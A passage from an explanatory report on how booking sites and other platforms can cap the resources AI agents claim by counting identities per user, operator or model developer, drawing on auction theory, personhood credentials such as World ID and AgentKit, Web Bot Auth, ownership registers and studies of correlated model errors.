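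Nag applied this to BRACE, a method for exchanging indivisible goods. Participants report what they have and want, and an algorithm finds prices that roughly balance supply and demand. In a large market, no single identity can gain much by misreporting, but Nag proved that a principal who controls many identities still can. Under certain assumptions about how smoothly prices respond, principals have no significant incentive to misreport only if each one's share of all identities shrinks towards zero as the market grows. On Moltbook, Gal Nagli's agents made up about a third of those registered, even by the lower of his two figures. Nag also showed that an allocation can be fair between identities but unfair between the principals behind them.

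The remedy is again to make identities costly. In a market with *n* identities, a principal with *m* of them must face a total cost of roughly

*m* × (*A*/√*n* + *B*/*n*),

where *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the market. The first part offsets what each identity can gain by misreporting, and the second offsets the principal's influence on prices. The necessary cost per identity falls as the market grows. A flat cap has no such advantage: while tables remain, an extra identity is worth $50 to R whether the site has a hundred customers or a million.

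Auctions offer another approach. In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) call an auction false-name-proof if each bidder does best by bidding honestly under a single name, whatever the others do. They show that a well-known design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, is not false-name-proof. In that auction, each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders get. Suppose one bidder values each of two goods at $7, and a rival wants only the pair and values it at $12. Bidding under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays $12, the value the rival loses. If the first bidder instead uses two names and bids $7 for one good under each, both names win. Without either name, the rival would get $12 of value, while with it the other name gets $7, so each name pays the $5 difference and the bidder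 pays $10 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues also proved that when bidders can bid on combinations of goods, no false-name-proof auction always gives the goods to those who value them most. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is false-name-proof and does give them to those bidders if the items are identical and each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Restaurant tables might meet those conditions if they are interchangeable, but not if someone needs three together for a large party. Even when the conditions are met, the auction does not limit anyone's share, so R could buy all 2,000 tables under its own name if nobody outbid it.

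A result about Bitcoin makes the conflict with caps clearer. Bitcoin miners compete for a reward by contributing computing power, and each miner's expected reward is proportional to the miner's share of the total. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved that this is the only rule that meets five conditions when miners care only about their average reward:

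- No miner's expected reward is negative.
- The system pays out the whole reward.
- Rewards depend on computing power, not on names.
- A miner cannot gain by splitting into several accounts.
- Miners who pool their power and divide the proceeds in proportion to it cannot all gain.

The table illustrates how other rules fail, using a miner with 4 units of computing power and a single rival who also has 4. It gives the first miner's expected share with one account and with four accounts of 1 unit each.

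| Reward in proportion to | One account | Four accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Its square | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Its square root | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Squaring makes splitting unprofitable, but four small miners could raise their joint share from 1/5 to 1/2 by merging. Using square roots instead removes the gain from merging but makes splitting profitable. Chen and colleagues showed that if miners dislike risk, no rule for awarding the reward by lottery prevents both splitting and pooling. Paying each miner an exact fraction of the reward solves this problem, which is relevant to platforms that distribute scarce items by lottery.

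Like the square-root rule, a flat cap gives a large party less than its proportional share, and the party can recover the difference by splitting into several identities. No formula can fix this, because a rule that removes the gain from splitting must give a large party at least as much under one name as under several, while a cap is meant to give it less. Proportional sharing resists splitting because it does not restrain large parties at all, and it also needs a measure of size that is hard to inflate, such as computing power or money. A platform that wants to hold R to ten tables therefore has to find out which identities belong to R, or count by something that R cannot easily multiply.

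## Counting by user

Counting by user suits scarce goods such as restaurant tables because it directly measures how much each person gets. It also leaves people free to choose any app, model or computer. Company S's 3,000 customers can each have a table even though they share an operator, and Ana can have her two tables no matter how many agents she runs.

People are also much harder to multiply than agents or companies. R's owner can register a sixth company for a small fee but is still one person and would get only 10 tables if the site could trace all 200 agents to that person.

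Charging for access does not have the same effect. Dominik Clemente, an engineer at the World Foundation, argues in DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* that agents with money can buy up scarce goods such as tickets, because a payment system does not check who is behind an agent. He thinks sales of high-demand goods need both a price and a limit per person. The foundation supports World, an identity network that sites can use to enforce such limits, so Clemente has an interest in that conclusion. But his argument is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a fee stopped R only once it exceeded the $50 that an extra identity was worth.

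### How personhood credentials work

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements: an issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to trace what the holder does with it.

A person first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government or a private organisation. The issuer asks for physical evidence, such as a passport or a visit in person, and checks that the person does not already have a credential. Biometrics are optional. For example, a state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

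The holder can then use the credential on many sites. When a site requires proof, the holder's device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case, it shows that the holder has a valid credential and has not yet used it on this site, or has used it fewer times than the site allows. The site identifies the holder only by a pseudonym that no other site receives, so it can count one person's uses but cannot match its records with another site's, even with the issuer's help.

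Adler and colleagues argue that AI cannot defeat such a system by itself, because it can't pass as a human in person or break the cryptography. They want several issuers, so that no single one can decide who takes part online. But a person can then get one credential from each issuer, which weakens a cap. If the booking site accepts three issuers and cannot match their records, R's owner can hold 30 tables. Accepting only one issuer brings the number back to 10 but lets that issuer decide who can book.

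### AgentKit and its counter

World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, issues a credential called World ID to people who let a device called the Orb scan their irises. In March 2026 it released AgentKit, a toolkit that lets holders vouch for their agents, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reports. The search service Exa uses it to give each person a free allowance. Exa's *World AgentKit* and a buyer's account by bykamo, in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, describe the process:

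1. The user creates a wallet for the agent, which is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's machine, and the public key determines the wallet's address.
2. The user registers that address by scanning a code with World's phone app. The app produces a zero-knowledge proof that the user has a World ID.
3. AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain, records the wallet's address together with an anonymous identifier for the user.
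4. When the agent asks Exa for a search, Exa replies with a challenge, and the agent signs it with the private key.
5. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds the user's identifier.
6. If that identifier has free requests left, Exa answers and adds one to its count.

Exa gives each person 100 free searches a month, shared among all of that person's agents. If R's owner registered all 200 agents, they would share 100 free searches instead of getting 20,000. Exa

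separately allows each person 100 free requests a month to fetch the contents of web pages. Both counters reset at the start of each calendar month, so someone could make 100 free searches on April 30 and another 100 on May 1. Exa was still offering the trial on these terms in late November 2026.

An agent that has used up the allowance, or that nobody has registered, can pay for each request through x402, a payment standard for agents. The counter therefore limits only free use. Someone who evaded it would save some money but would not take searches away from anyone else, so Exa can tolerate more evasion than a site with a fixed number of tables.

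AgentKit can also check for a human without counting anything. Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for agents, gives agents with a valid AgentKit proof a browser that bot-detection companies recognise, and gives other paying agents a standard one. The process described in Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* has no counter, so one person could apparently get the better browser for any number of agents. In October 2026, World also began offering banks its tools, including a way to verify AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). A bank or platform that wants a cap has to add the counter itself.

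### The trial with 500 hats

World tested a per-person limit by offering 500 hats to people with a World ID, one hat each. Their agents found the online shop, applied a discount code and placed the order. Unchained reported that people in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500, and that extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats. The hats were listed at $100, but bykamo, a developer in Kyoto, paid nothing for the hat or shipping, so the trial was a giveaway.

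bykamo noticed that the discount code ended in the same characters as the anonymous identifier from the registration. This suggests that the shop computes the code from the identifier, in which case a person who asks again through another agent just gets the same code.

The trial shows that a real shop can apply one limit to all of a person's agents. That limit would have stopped R's owner from getting 200 hats with 200 agents. But the trial cannot show how many of the 500 hats went to people who claimed them for themselves, because a buyer who also used nine friends' World IDs would look the same in the shop's records as ten separate buyers. Neither account mentions any attempt at this.

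Buyers also had little reason to try. The hats were worth $50,000 in total at list price, but a promotional hat would probably resell for much less than $100, and each buyer would have had to recruit another person to get one more. R's tables are worth $10,000, and R can sell them and book more. The shop also had to send the hats to postal addresses, which gave it another way to notice one buyer with many identifiers, while a restaurant booking doesn't need an address.

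### One root credential per person

In a Gradient Institute report, Reid and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for agents in general. They would tie every agent to a principal and allow each human principal at most one root credential, from which the identities of that person's agents derive. If 50 agents then endorse a seller, a reputation system can detect that they all belong to one person and disregard their number. The report also recommends searching for groups of agents with suspiciously similar behaviour, as online marketplaces do with fake reviews, to catch what the credentials miss.

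According to the report, much of this infrastructure does not exist yet. A company that hosts agents can issue identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do so for agents it does not control. People who host their own agents have no comparable issuer, and nobody can compel them to adopt a standard. The report compares the problem to encrypting websites, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. No organisation has the authority and funding to do the same for agents.

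Withdrawing a credential is also difficult because the issuer may not know which sites rely on it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

This warning applies to Ana because her agent runs on her own computer and no company vouches for it. AgentKit partly solves her problem because World vouches for Ana rather than her agent, and she can register the agent's wallet herself. But she needs an Orb scan, and the booking site has to accept World ID.

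### Selling and renting credentials

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a proof-of-personhood system by what an attacker pays for each credential after the first. Ideally, the first would be free and every further one infinitely expensive. In practice, people can sell or lend their credentials, so the attacker's cost depends on how much they will accept for them.

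The best-documented case is Idena, a blockchain that started in 2019 and aimed to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, everyone had to solve a set of puzzles within the same two minutes, so that nobody could maintain many accounts alone. Idena also discouraged people from selling their accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw the locked money right after the sale, which would cancel the account's status as a verified human, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

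These measures kept out bots and largely prevented account sales, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024). People rented out their accounts instead. They kept solving the puzzles while someone else controlled the account, and at best they were paid for it. Each session took about half an hour and could earn $2 to $14 in rewards. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest controlled 19% of the accounts.

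Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little to gain from exaggerating the failure. The danger may still be smaller in other systems, because Idena paid people just for having an account. A booking site pays nobody, but its tables can be resold, so R has a reason to pay people itself.

There is also evidence that people buy and sell World IDs. In August 2024 police in Singapore arrested five people on suspicion of buying and selling accounts with World, then called Worldcoin, and seized more than 200 phones. Three of the five had allegedly recruited people to sign up and hand over their accounts for cash, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024). By September the police were investigating seven people, according to The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and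 selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024). The police did not publish a price per account, and the number of phones does not show how many accounts were sold.

The prices on Idena are low compared with what R could earn. With only its owner's credential, R gets 10 tables, worth $50. With 40 rented credentials as well, it gets 41 × 10 = 410 tables, worth $2,050. If each rented credential costs $14, R pays $560 and keeps $1,490. R would profit most from renting 199 credentials, enough for all 2,000 tables, and would keep $7,214. R is therefore limited by how many willing people it can find. Recruiting 199 people is much slower than starting 199 agents, but the evidence from Idena suggests that it is feasible.

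R might have to pay more than $14, since people may worry about what someone else will do with their credentials. But someone who never books restaurants loses nothing by lending out an allowance for tables. Lowering the cap to two tables would reduce a credential's value to $10, so renting one for $14 would lose money, but renting one for $2 would still be profitable.

Personhood credentials also make bans more effective. Adler and colleagues point out that a site can suspend a credential and refuse any new account that uses it. If the site catches R's 40 credentials, R has to find 40 more people. Adler and colleagues also suggest making renting harder by having credentials expire or requiring holders to prove their identity again from time to time. Idena required this every few weeks, but the people who had rented out their accounts came back to do it.

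A credential shows that a person approved an agent, but not that the person wants the table. A check for personhood would have given each of Nelson Bunker Hunt's three daughters a separate soybean limit, even though their father was behind the trades. A booking site therefore needs a rule about control, like the CFTC's, so that R's rented credentials count towards R's cap. It also needs a way to find out who is giving the orders.

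### Organisations as users

Many users are not people. When a hospital's agent books a table for a staff dinner, the user is the hospital. The hospital can't register the agent itself, because Adler and colleagues define a person as a human being and World scans only humans, so an employee has to register it.

Suppose 40 hospital departments each want one table, and one administrator has registered the agent that books for all of them. The site counts the departments as one person and gives them 10 tables. If each department deserves its own allowance, the measure of false aggregation is 40 − 10 = 30. The administrator can't book a private dinner either, because the hospital has used up the allowance. If the administrator resigns, the hospital has to register its agent again under someone else's World ID.

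Counting by employee has the opposite effect. A firm's cap grows with its number of employees, so the largest firms would be the least restricted. A hospital with 3,000 employees could hold 30,000 tables. If R's five companies have eight employees each, the owner and staff could hold 410 tables. That is as many as with 40 rented credentials, but R would not have to pay rent, because employees already take instructions from the company.

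The site could instead give each organisation its own cap and use company registers to identify them. R's five companies would then get 50 tables, or 10 if the site also counted companies with the same owner together, as the CFTC does. The hospital would still be 30 tables short. Futures regulators exempt businesses with a genuine need, and a booking site could similarly raise the cap for a hospital that explains what the tables are for. Somebody would have to review each request, which is practical for hospitals but not for millions of individuals.

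Exa avoids the difficulty by letting customers use an ordinary paid account, to which the per-person counter does not apply. A restaurant cannot do the same because it has no extra tables to sell.

It is also unclear whom an employee's credential represents. A nurse who books one table for the ward and another for a birthday acts for two users with one World ID, so the site has to ask which user each booking is for. The nurse then has a reason to name whichever user has allowance left. The same problem arises with agents that several people share.

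### People without a credential

World had verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries by March 2026, according to The Defiant. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. If S's 3,000 customers were a random sample of humanity, about seven of them would have a World ID, and the rest could not book anything on a site that required one.

Some people cannot easily get an iris scan from World. The Defiant lists suspensions and investigations of World's biometric data collection in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea. Kenya's High Court ruled that World's 2023 data collection there was illegal, and Spain ordered World to delete the iris scans it had collected there. Others may be able to get a scan but object to giving a company their biometric data.

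More ways to enrol would help. Clemente said that later versions of AgentKit would accept passports with a readable chip. Many people have no passport, though. The site could also accept other issuers, but each one would give R's owner another credential to use.

A site can also serve people without credentials on worse terms. Exa charges them, and Browserbase gives them a standard browser. This is harder for the booking site. If it let every unverified account hold just two tables, R could open 1,000 accounts and get all 2,000 tables. Setting aside a fixed share of the tables for unverified users would be safer. R might take that whole share, but its unverified accounts couldn't take the rest. The site could also rely on operators such as S to keep an anonymous counter for each customer.

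### Linking a person's agents

A cap per user works only if the site can tell which agents belong to the same person. Heather Flanagan, an identity specialist who co-wrote *Personhood credentials*, objects to the tracking this could lead to. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who uses agents to manage a medical condition, look for housing, plan for retirement and find new work without current clients knowing. If different services could link these agents to one another and to their user, they could piece together much of that person's life.

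Flanagan argues that instructions to agents can reveal more than browsing history does. Someone who visits several airline websites is probably planning a trip. An agent's instructions might also show that the traveller has a particular illness, cannot spend more than a certain amount and is going to a job interview that must be kept secret from an employer. Flanagan accepts that services have good reasons to identify agents, such as settling who is liable for a mistake, but points out that a site can check whether an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission.

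But counting users does not require a shared identifier. If each user had a different pseudonym at each service, as Adler and colleagues propose, the booking site and a pharmacy could each enforce a limit without being able to match their records.

AgentKit offers weaker protection. AgentBook gives all of a person's agents the same identifier, and any site that uses AgentKit can look up a registered wallet. Two sites could compare identifiers and learn that they serve the same person, but not who that person is. However, the hat shop needed a delivery address for each order, and the discount code apparently came from the buyer's identifier. If the shop kept both the address and the identifier, it could connect a name to that person's activity on every other site that recorded the identifier. World could prevent this by giving each site a different identifier for the same person.

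Separate identifiers weaken the cap because sites can no longer enforce a limit together. If five booking sites offered tables at the same restaurants, R's owner could hold 10 bookings on each, or 50 in total. To prevent this, the sites would need a common identifier for bookings, but that would let them combine their records of where a person eats.

Adler and colleagues note that their system does not stop sites from recognising someone in other ways, such as by browser settings. Separate identifiers for each site also don't help a person whose agents all use one large platform for medicines, job applications and restaurant bookings. That platform could keep a different pseudonym for each limit, since it can count a person's restaurant bookings without knowing what medicines they buy.

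## Counting by operator

The operator controls how its agents behave, so it can fix most of what goes wrong. If S's agents all contact the booking site at 9 a.m., S can spread their requests over an hour or switch the agents off. S's customers cannot do either and may not know there is a problem. The site can also sign a contract with S, charge S for exceeding a limit and, if necessary, sue S, whereas suing 3,000 diners over one table each would make no sense.

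A site might deal with a hundred operators and a million users, so it can review each operator by hand. Counting by operator also gives a clear answer when an agent serves several people. If six friends book one dinner through S, the table counts against S, whichever friend asked for it.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, wants operators to take more responsibility. Its *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from websites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company thinks sites should be able to hold users accountable even when they act through agents. Cloudflare also wants sites to be able to recognise operators and hold them accountable, because agents work around the clock and in parallel, which no user could do alone.

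### How Web Bot Auth works

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the name they give in each request. But anyone can copy a name, and unrelated cloud customers may share an address. Web Bot Auth is a protocol that uses digital signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current version, which normally works as follows:

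1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a fixed address under its web domain.
2. When an agent contacts a site, it signs the request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site's domain and the address of the operator's keys, and includes an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a description of what the signature covers and the address of the keys.
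4. If the site does not have the public key yet, it downloads the key from that address and stores it.
5. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, the site attributes the request to that address and can count it towards a cap.

If all of S's agents sign this way, the booking site can add up their bookings without learning who the customers are. S can also replace its keys without losing its record, because the site identifies S by the address rather than the key.

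A signature that covers only the site's domain works for any request to that site until it expires, so someone who copied a signed request could use up S's allowance before then. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The protocol also lets agents sign the page address and the content of the request, and a booking site would be wise to require both.

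The signature does not show which company runs the agent. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them, and they note that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. In the default version, each host name has its own address for keys, and the owner of a domain can create any number of host names under it. R could therefore use a single domain to appear as 200 operators. If the site counted by domain instead, R could buy more domains, which usually cost much less than the $50 that an extra identity is worth.

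A site that wants to enforce a cap therefore has to ask operators to register and prove which company they are. A related draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a file in which operators can publish their identity, purpose and the request rate sites should expect. This makes registration easier, but the site still has to check the information because operators supply it themselves.

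Ana is her own operator, so her two tables fit easily within a cap of ten. Web Bot Auth suits her less well. Meunier and Major advise against keys that represent an individual, because sites could use them to track that person.

### Who signs so far

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has not finished work on Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major state that an IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026 and that the current version expires on 5 March 2027. Companies had already begun using the protocol by then. Rijo reports that Cloudflare added it to its bot verification programme in July 2025 and that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests.

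Other large operators sign only some of their traffic. Google does not yet sign every request, so its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October 2026. The security company DataDome noticed the change in its traffic data but still saw relatively few signed requests at the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

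A booking site that refused unsigned requests would therefore turn away many honest agents. It could instead make all unsigned agents share one allowance, but they have nothing in common except the missing signature. Payment does not necessarily identify them either. Search Engine Journal points out that agents can use the x402 payment standard to try a service without opening an account, so the seller has no record of which company tried it.

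Even a valid signature may name the wrong company. Lee's *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's category of "signed agents", which act for end users but carry the signature of the platform they run on. Browserbase was one of the first platforms in this category. If S used Browserbase's browsers without adding its own signature, the booking site would see Browserbase as the operator. As of September 2026, Amazon's AgentCore signed all customers' browser traffic with one key, though Rijo notes that Amazon planned to give customers their own. If R and S both used AgentCore's browser, R's companies and S's customers would have to share ten tables on a site that counted by signature.

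The protocol offers a way around this, because a request can carry several signatures. The browser company can sign to show where the request came from, and S can sign to show which operator sent it. The site can then count by S's signature.

### Caps that already apply to organisations

Cloud companies and model companies already limit agents by customer organisation or account, since they know who pays them. AWS allows each account 1,000 agents by default. It also allows each account 11,000 "workload identities", which agents use to access other services. Requests to start, stop and run agents are limited to 1,000 per second.

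Anthropic's *Rate limits* likewise sets limits for each organisation. They cover requests per minute and the number of input and output tokens, which are short pieces of text. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists three standard tiers (Start, Build and Scale) and a custom tier for some larger customers. A sample response in Anthropic's developer documentation shows an organisation with limits of 4,000 requests, 10 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens per minute for Claude Opus 5.5. If R's 200 agents shared those limits, each could make an average of 20 requests per minute, and starting more agents would reduce that average without raising the total.

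OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them, but not for individual users. Some groups of models share a limit, so an organisation cannot get a larger allowance by dividing its requests among the models in a group. According to its documentation for the older version of its Foundry service, Microsoft applies quotas for OpenAI models to each subscription, region and type of model, rather than to the whole customer organisation. A customer with two subscriptions can therefore have two allowances.

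Suppliers can tolerate this because they earn money from customers who use more, but a booking site with a fixed number of tables cannot. The suppliers' limits are also far too high to help the site. An operator with 1,000 agents could hold 10,000 tables under a cap of ten per agent.

### When honest customers share a cap

The main objection to counting by operator is that it punishes honest people for using the same service as an attacker. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) discusses what happens when a site detects an attack from an agent platform. The site would usually block further requests from the same source, but that could also block every honest user of the platform, such as someone ordering a pizza. The problem gets worse as more people use the same few platforms. Sites also have trouble telling attackers from other users, because agents on one platform run the same software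 on the same kind of machine.

A cap has a similar effect even when nobody misbehaves. S's 3,000 customers share ten tables, so only one customer in 300 gets a table. An assistant company with ten customers could serve them all. People who wanted a table would have a reason to leave S for a smaller company, even if S had the better assistant.

S could avoid this by splitting itself into 300 companies with ten customers each. A cap that is much too low for honest operators therefore gives them the same reason to evade it that R has. It also makes evasion harder to detect, because a group of small companies with one owner would no longer be a sign of a reseller.

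If S stays within the cap, it has to decide which customers get the ten tables. AWS's *Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* explains how operators can divide a shared agent service among their customers. The operator gives each customer a separate key and limits that customer's requests, model calls, memory and tool use. It can let customers exceed these limits when the system is quiet. S could use these controls to limit each customer to one table if the site allowed S enough tables.

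But S's idea of a fair division may differ from the site's. AWS advises against slowing all customers equally, because premium customers have paid for better service. If S follows that advice, the ten tables will go to its premium customers. If the site introduced the cap to stop people from buying their way to a table, they could still do so by paying S instead of R.

In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against a single account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent, Rijo reports. For a cap, however, the identifier is only as reliable as the operator's accounts. Someone with three accounts at S may look like three customers, and a dishonest operator could invent accounts.

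### Scaling the cap to customer numbers

The site could instead set each operator's cap in proportion to its number of customers. At one table per customer, S could hold 3,000 tables and serve all its customers. But R could claim to have 2,000 customers and hold 2,000 tables, without creating any extra companies or agents.

The site could check a sample of the claimed customers and fine operators for any who do not exist. Suppose it checks 10% of them before R can resell the tables. Each invented customer then has a 90% chance of earning R $5, or $4.50 on average. Because R pays the fine only 10% of the time, it has to be more than $45 per invented customer to make the claim unprofitable. At that rate, R would owe more than $90,000 for 2,000 invented customers if the site checked them all.

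R's companies may not have that much money, so the site would need a deposit. At $45 per customer, S would have to deposit $135,000. S would get the money back, but a new assistant company might not be able to raise it. Checks also require S to reveal some of its customers to the site or an outside auditor.

Accurate customer counts can still overstate demand. If one person uses three assistant apps, all three operators count that person as a customer, and the person can get three tables. S may also have many customers who never book restaurants. If 2,000 of its 3,000 customers stayed at home, S could give the other 1,000 three tables each.

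An operator can invent customers more easily than it can fake spending. *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI raised an organisation's limits as it spent more. In September 2025, an organisation that had spent $5 could send 500,000 tokens per minute to GPT-5. At $250 the limit was 4 million, and at $1,000 it was 40 million.

The gain from splitting is hard to remove, as these numbers illustrate. Someone who divided $1,000 equally among 200 organisations would have reached the first tier with each and had a combined limit of 100 million tokens per minute, 2.5 times the limit for one organisation. With four organisations that had each spent $250, the combined limit would have been only 16 million. A tier system can therefore raise or lower the combined limit, depending on how many organisations the spending is split among. This matters less to OpenAI,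 which still charges for every token, than it would to a site where holding a table is free.

A booking site could also base an operator's cap on its record, such as how many of its past customers turned up for dinner. This would measure real demand better than spending does, although people who buy tables from R turn up too.

### Evasion through extra companies

R's five companies can hold 50 tables, worth $250, unless the site traces them to their common owner.

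To get all 2,000 tables, R would need 195 more companies. Companies cost more than agents, but some are cheap enough to be a concern. Kentucky, for example, charges $40 to register a limited liability company, so R would pay $7,800 for 195 companies and gain tables worth $9,750, for a profit of $1,950.

Besides the fee, each company needs an address and may have to file annual reports and tax returns, and a site can ask for a bank account in the company's name. These requirements could easily bring the total cost above $50, so R would not form a company just to hold ten tables once. But R can keep using the company, and at ten tables a week even one that costs $500 pays for itself in ten weeks.

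A lower cap for new operators would slow R down. Anthropic similarly starts some new organisations in an evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises the limits automatically as they build up a usage history. If the booking site started new operators at two tables, a new company would at first earn R only $10 a week. But honest new operators would have the same low cap, and R could wait or buy an older company that has never traded.

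Extra companies also weaken the argument that a site can sue the operator. S has customers, income and a reputation to protect. A company that R formed last week may have none of these, and R can abandon it once the site sends a bill. The site can ask for a deposit or make the owner personally responsible for the company's debts, but it has to know who the owner is.

### What a platform can learn about owners

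The site could look for the owners in company registers, but many list only directors or a contact address. A director may also be a nominee, who lends their name to the company and takes instructions from someone else. If R's five companies have five different nominees, the site might find nothing that connects them.

Some countries also require companies to report their beneficial owners, mainly to fight money laundering. These laws commonly use a threshold of 25%, compared with 10% in the futures rule. The United Kingdom's public register lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who control it in certain other ways. The UK began requiring these people to verify their identity in November 2025. The register is unusually useful for enforcing a cap because a site can search it for free.

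Access is more limited in the European Union. The EU's highest court ruled in November 2022 that opening ownership registers to the general public violated the rights to privacy and data protection. A 2024 directive, with a July 2026 deadline for member states, gives access to people with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering, such as journalists. A booking site that wants to know who is hoarding tables would have trouble showing such an interest, so it would probably have to ask operators to provide their own register extracts.

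In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. The Treasury's financial crimes agency, FinCEN, began collecting these reports in January 2024. In March 2025 it issued an interim rule exempting all companies formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they did not have to name owners who were US persons. The database was never open to the public, so booking sites lost little information they could have used directly. But the exemption let R form a company in Kentucky without telling the federal government who owned it.

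US sanctions use a higher threshold. If sanctioned people together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, US persons generally have to treat the company as sanctioned too. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has added sanctioned owners' stakes together since 2014, so two unconnected sanctioned people with 25% each are enough. The rule doesn't cover companies that sanctioned people control but don't own. The companies it does cover need not appear on any government list, so banks and traders have to investigate their customers' owners or pay someone to do it.

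The Commerce Department adopted a similar test for export controls in September 2025. Its rule extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to any company they own 50% or more of. The department suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return a year later unless the department extended the suspension, so it is worth checking whether it is in force before relying on it.

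The level of the threshold determines how easily R can avoid it. Suppose R's owner holds the same share of all five companies and divides the rest among different friends. The figures below show how many tables the five companies can hold if the site looks only at ownership.

| Owner's share of each company | 10% threshold | 25% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
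| 30% | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 15% | 10 | 50 | 50 |

A low threshold catches more evasion but groups more unrelated operators. If an investment fund owns 12% of S and 12% of a competitor, a 10% rule would make the two companies share a cap even though they never coordinate. A 50% rule would leave them separate. The site could also combine a high ownership threshold with a test of control, since R's owner gives the orders whatever the size of the stake.

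Whichever threshold it chooses, the site needs a rule for operators whose owners it cannot identify. Under the suspended export rule, an exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer had to find out how much it owned or apply for a licence. A booking site could likewise make all operators with undisclosed owners share one allowance until they provide evidence of who owns them. R's five companies could then hold at most ten tables between them, and the site would not have to prove that they belong together. Honest operators could get their own allowance by naming their owners, and the site could investigate only those whose answers look false.

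## Counting by model developer

Agents that run on the same model can make the same choice at the same moment even if their owners have never met. A cap per user won't prevent the resulting rush of requests, and neither will a cap per operator if the users are spread over many companies. If S's 3,000 customers instead used 300 small assistant companies, all running the same developer's model, each operator would send only ten requests.

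The futures rule on substantially identical strategies would not apply here, since it requires one person to hold or control several of the accounts. That requirement makes practical sense, because a trader cannot obey a limit that depends on what strangers hold. A developer has more influence than a trader, because one change to a model can alter the behaviour of every agent that uses it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose among eight products on a mock shopping page. When the researchers switched from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to the official release, the agents favoured the top row of the page instead of the bottom row.

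Counting by developer makes most sense if agents from different developers behave differently. Recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

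| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Added by a shared company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 points |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 points |

The last column adjusts for differences in the models' accuracy. A shared company explains only a small part of the agreement. On HuggingFace, a shared base architecture added 7.6 points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. If this pattern continues, a platform will learn less from the developer's name as models improve.

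In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found something similar in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value could explain. The remaining trading was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect of sharing a company.

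Shared errors are a problem for platforms that pool judgements. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on average, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving each developer one vote would therefore not make the votes independent.

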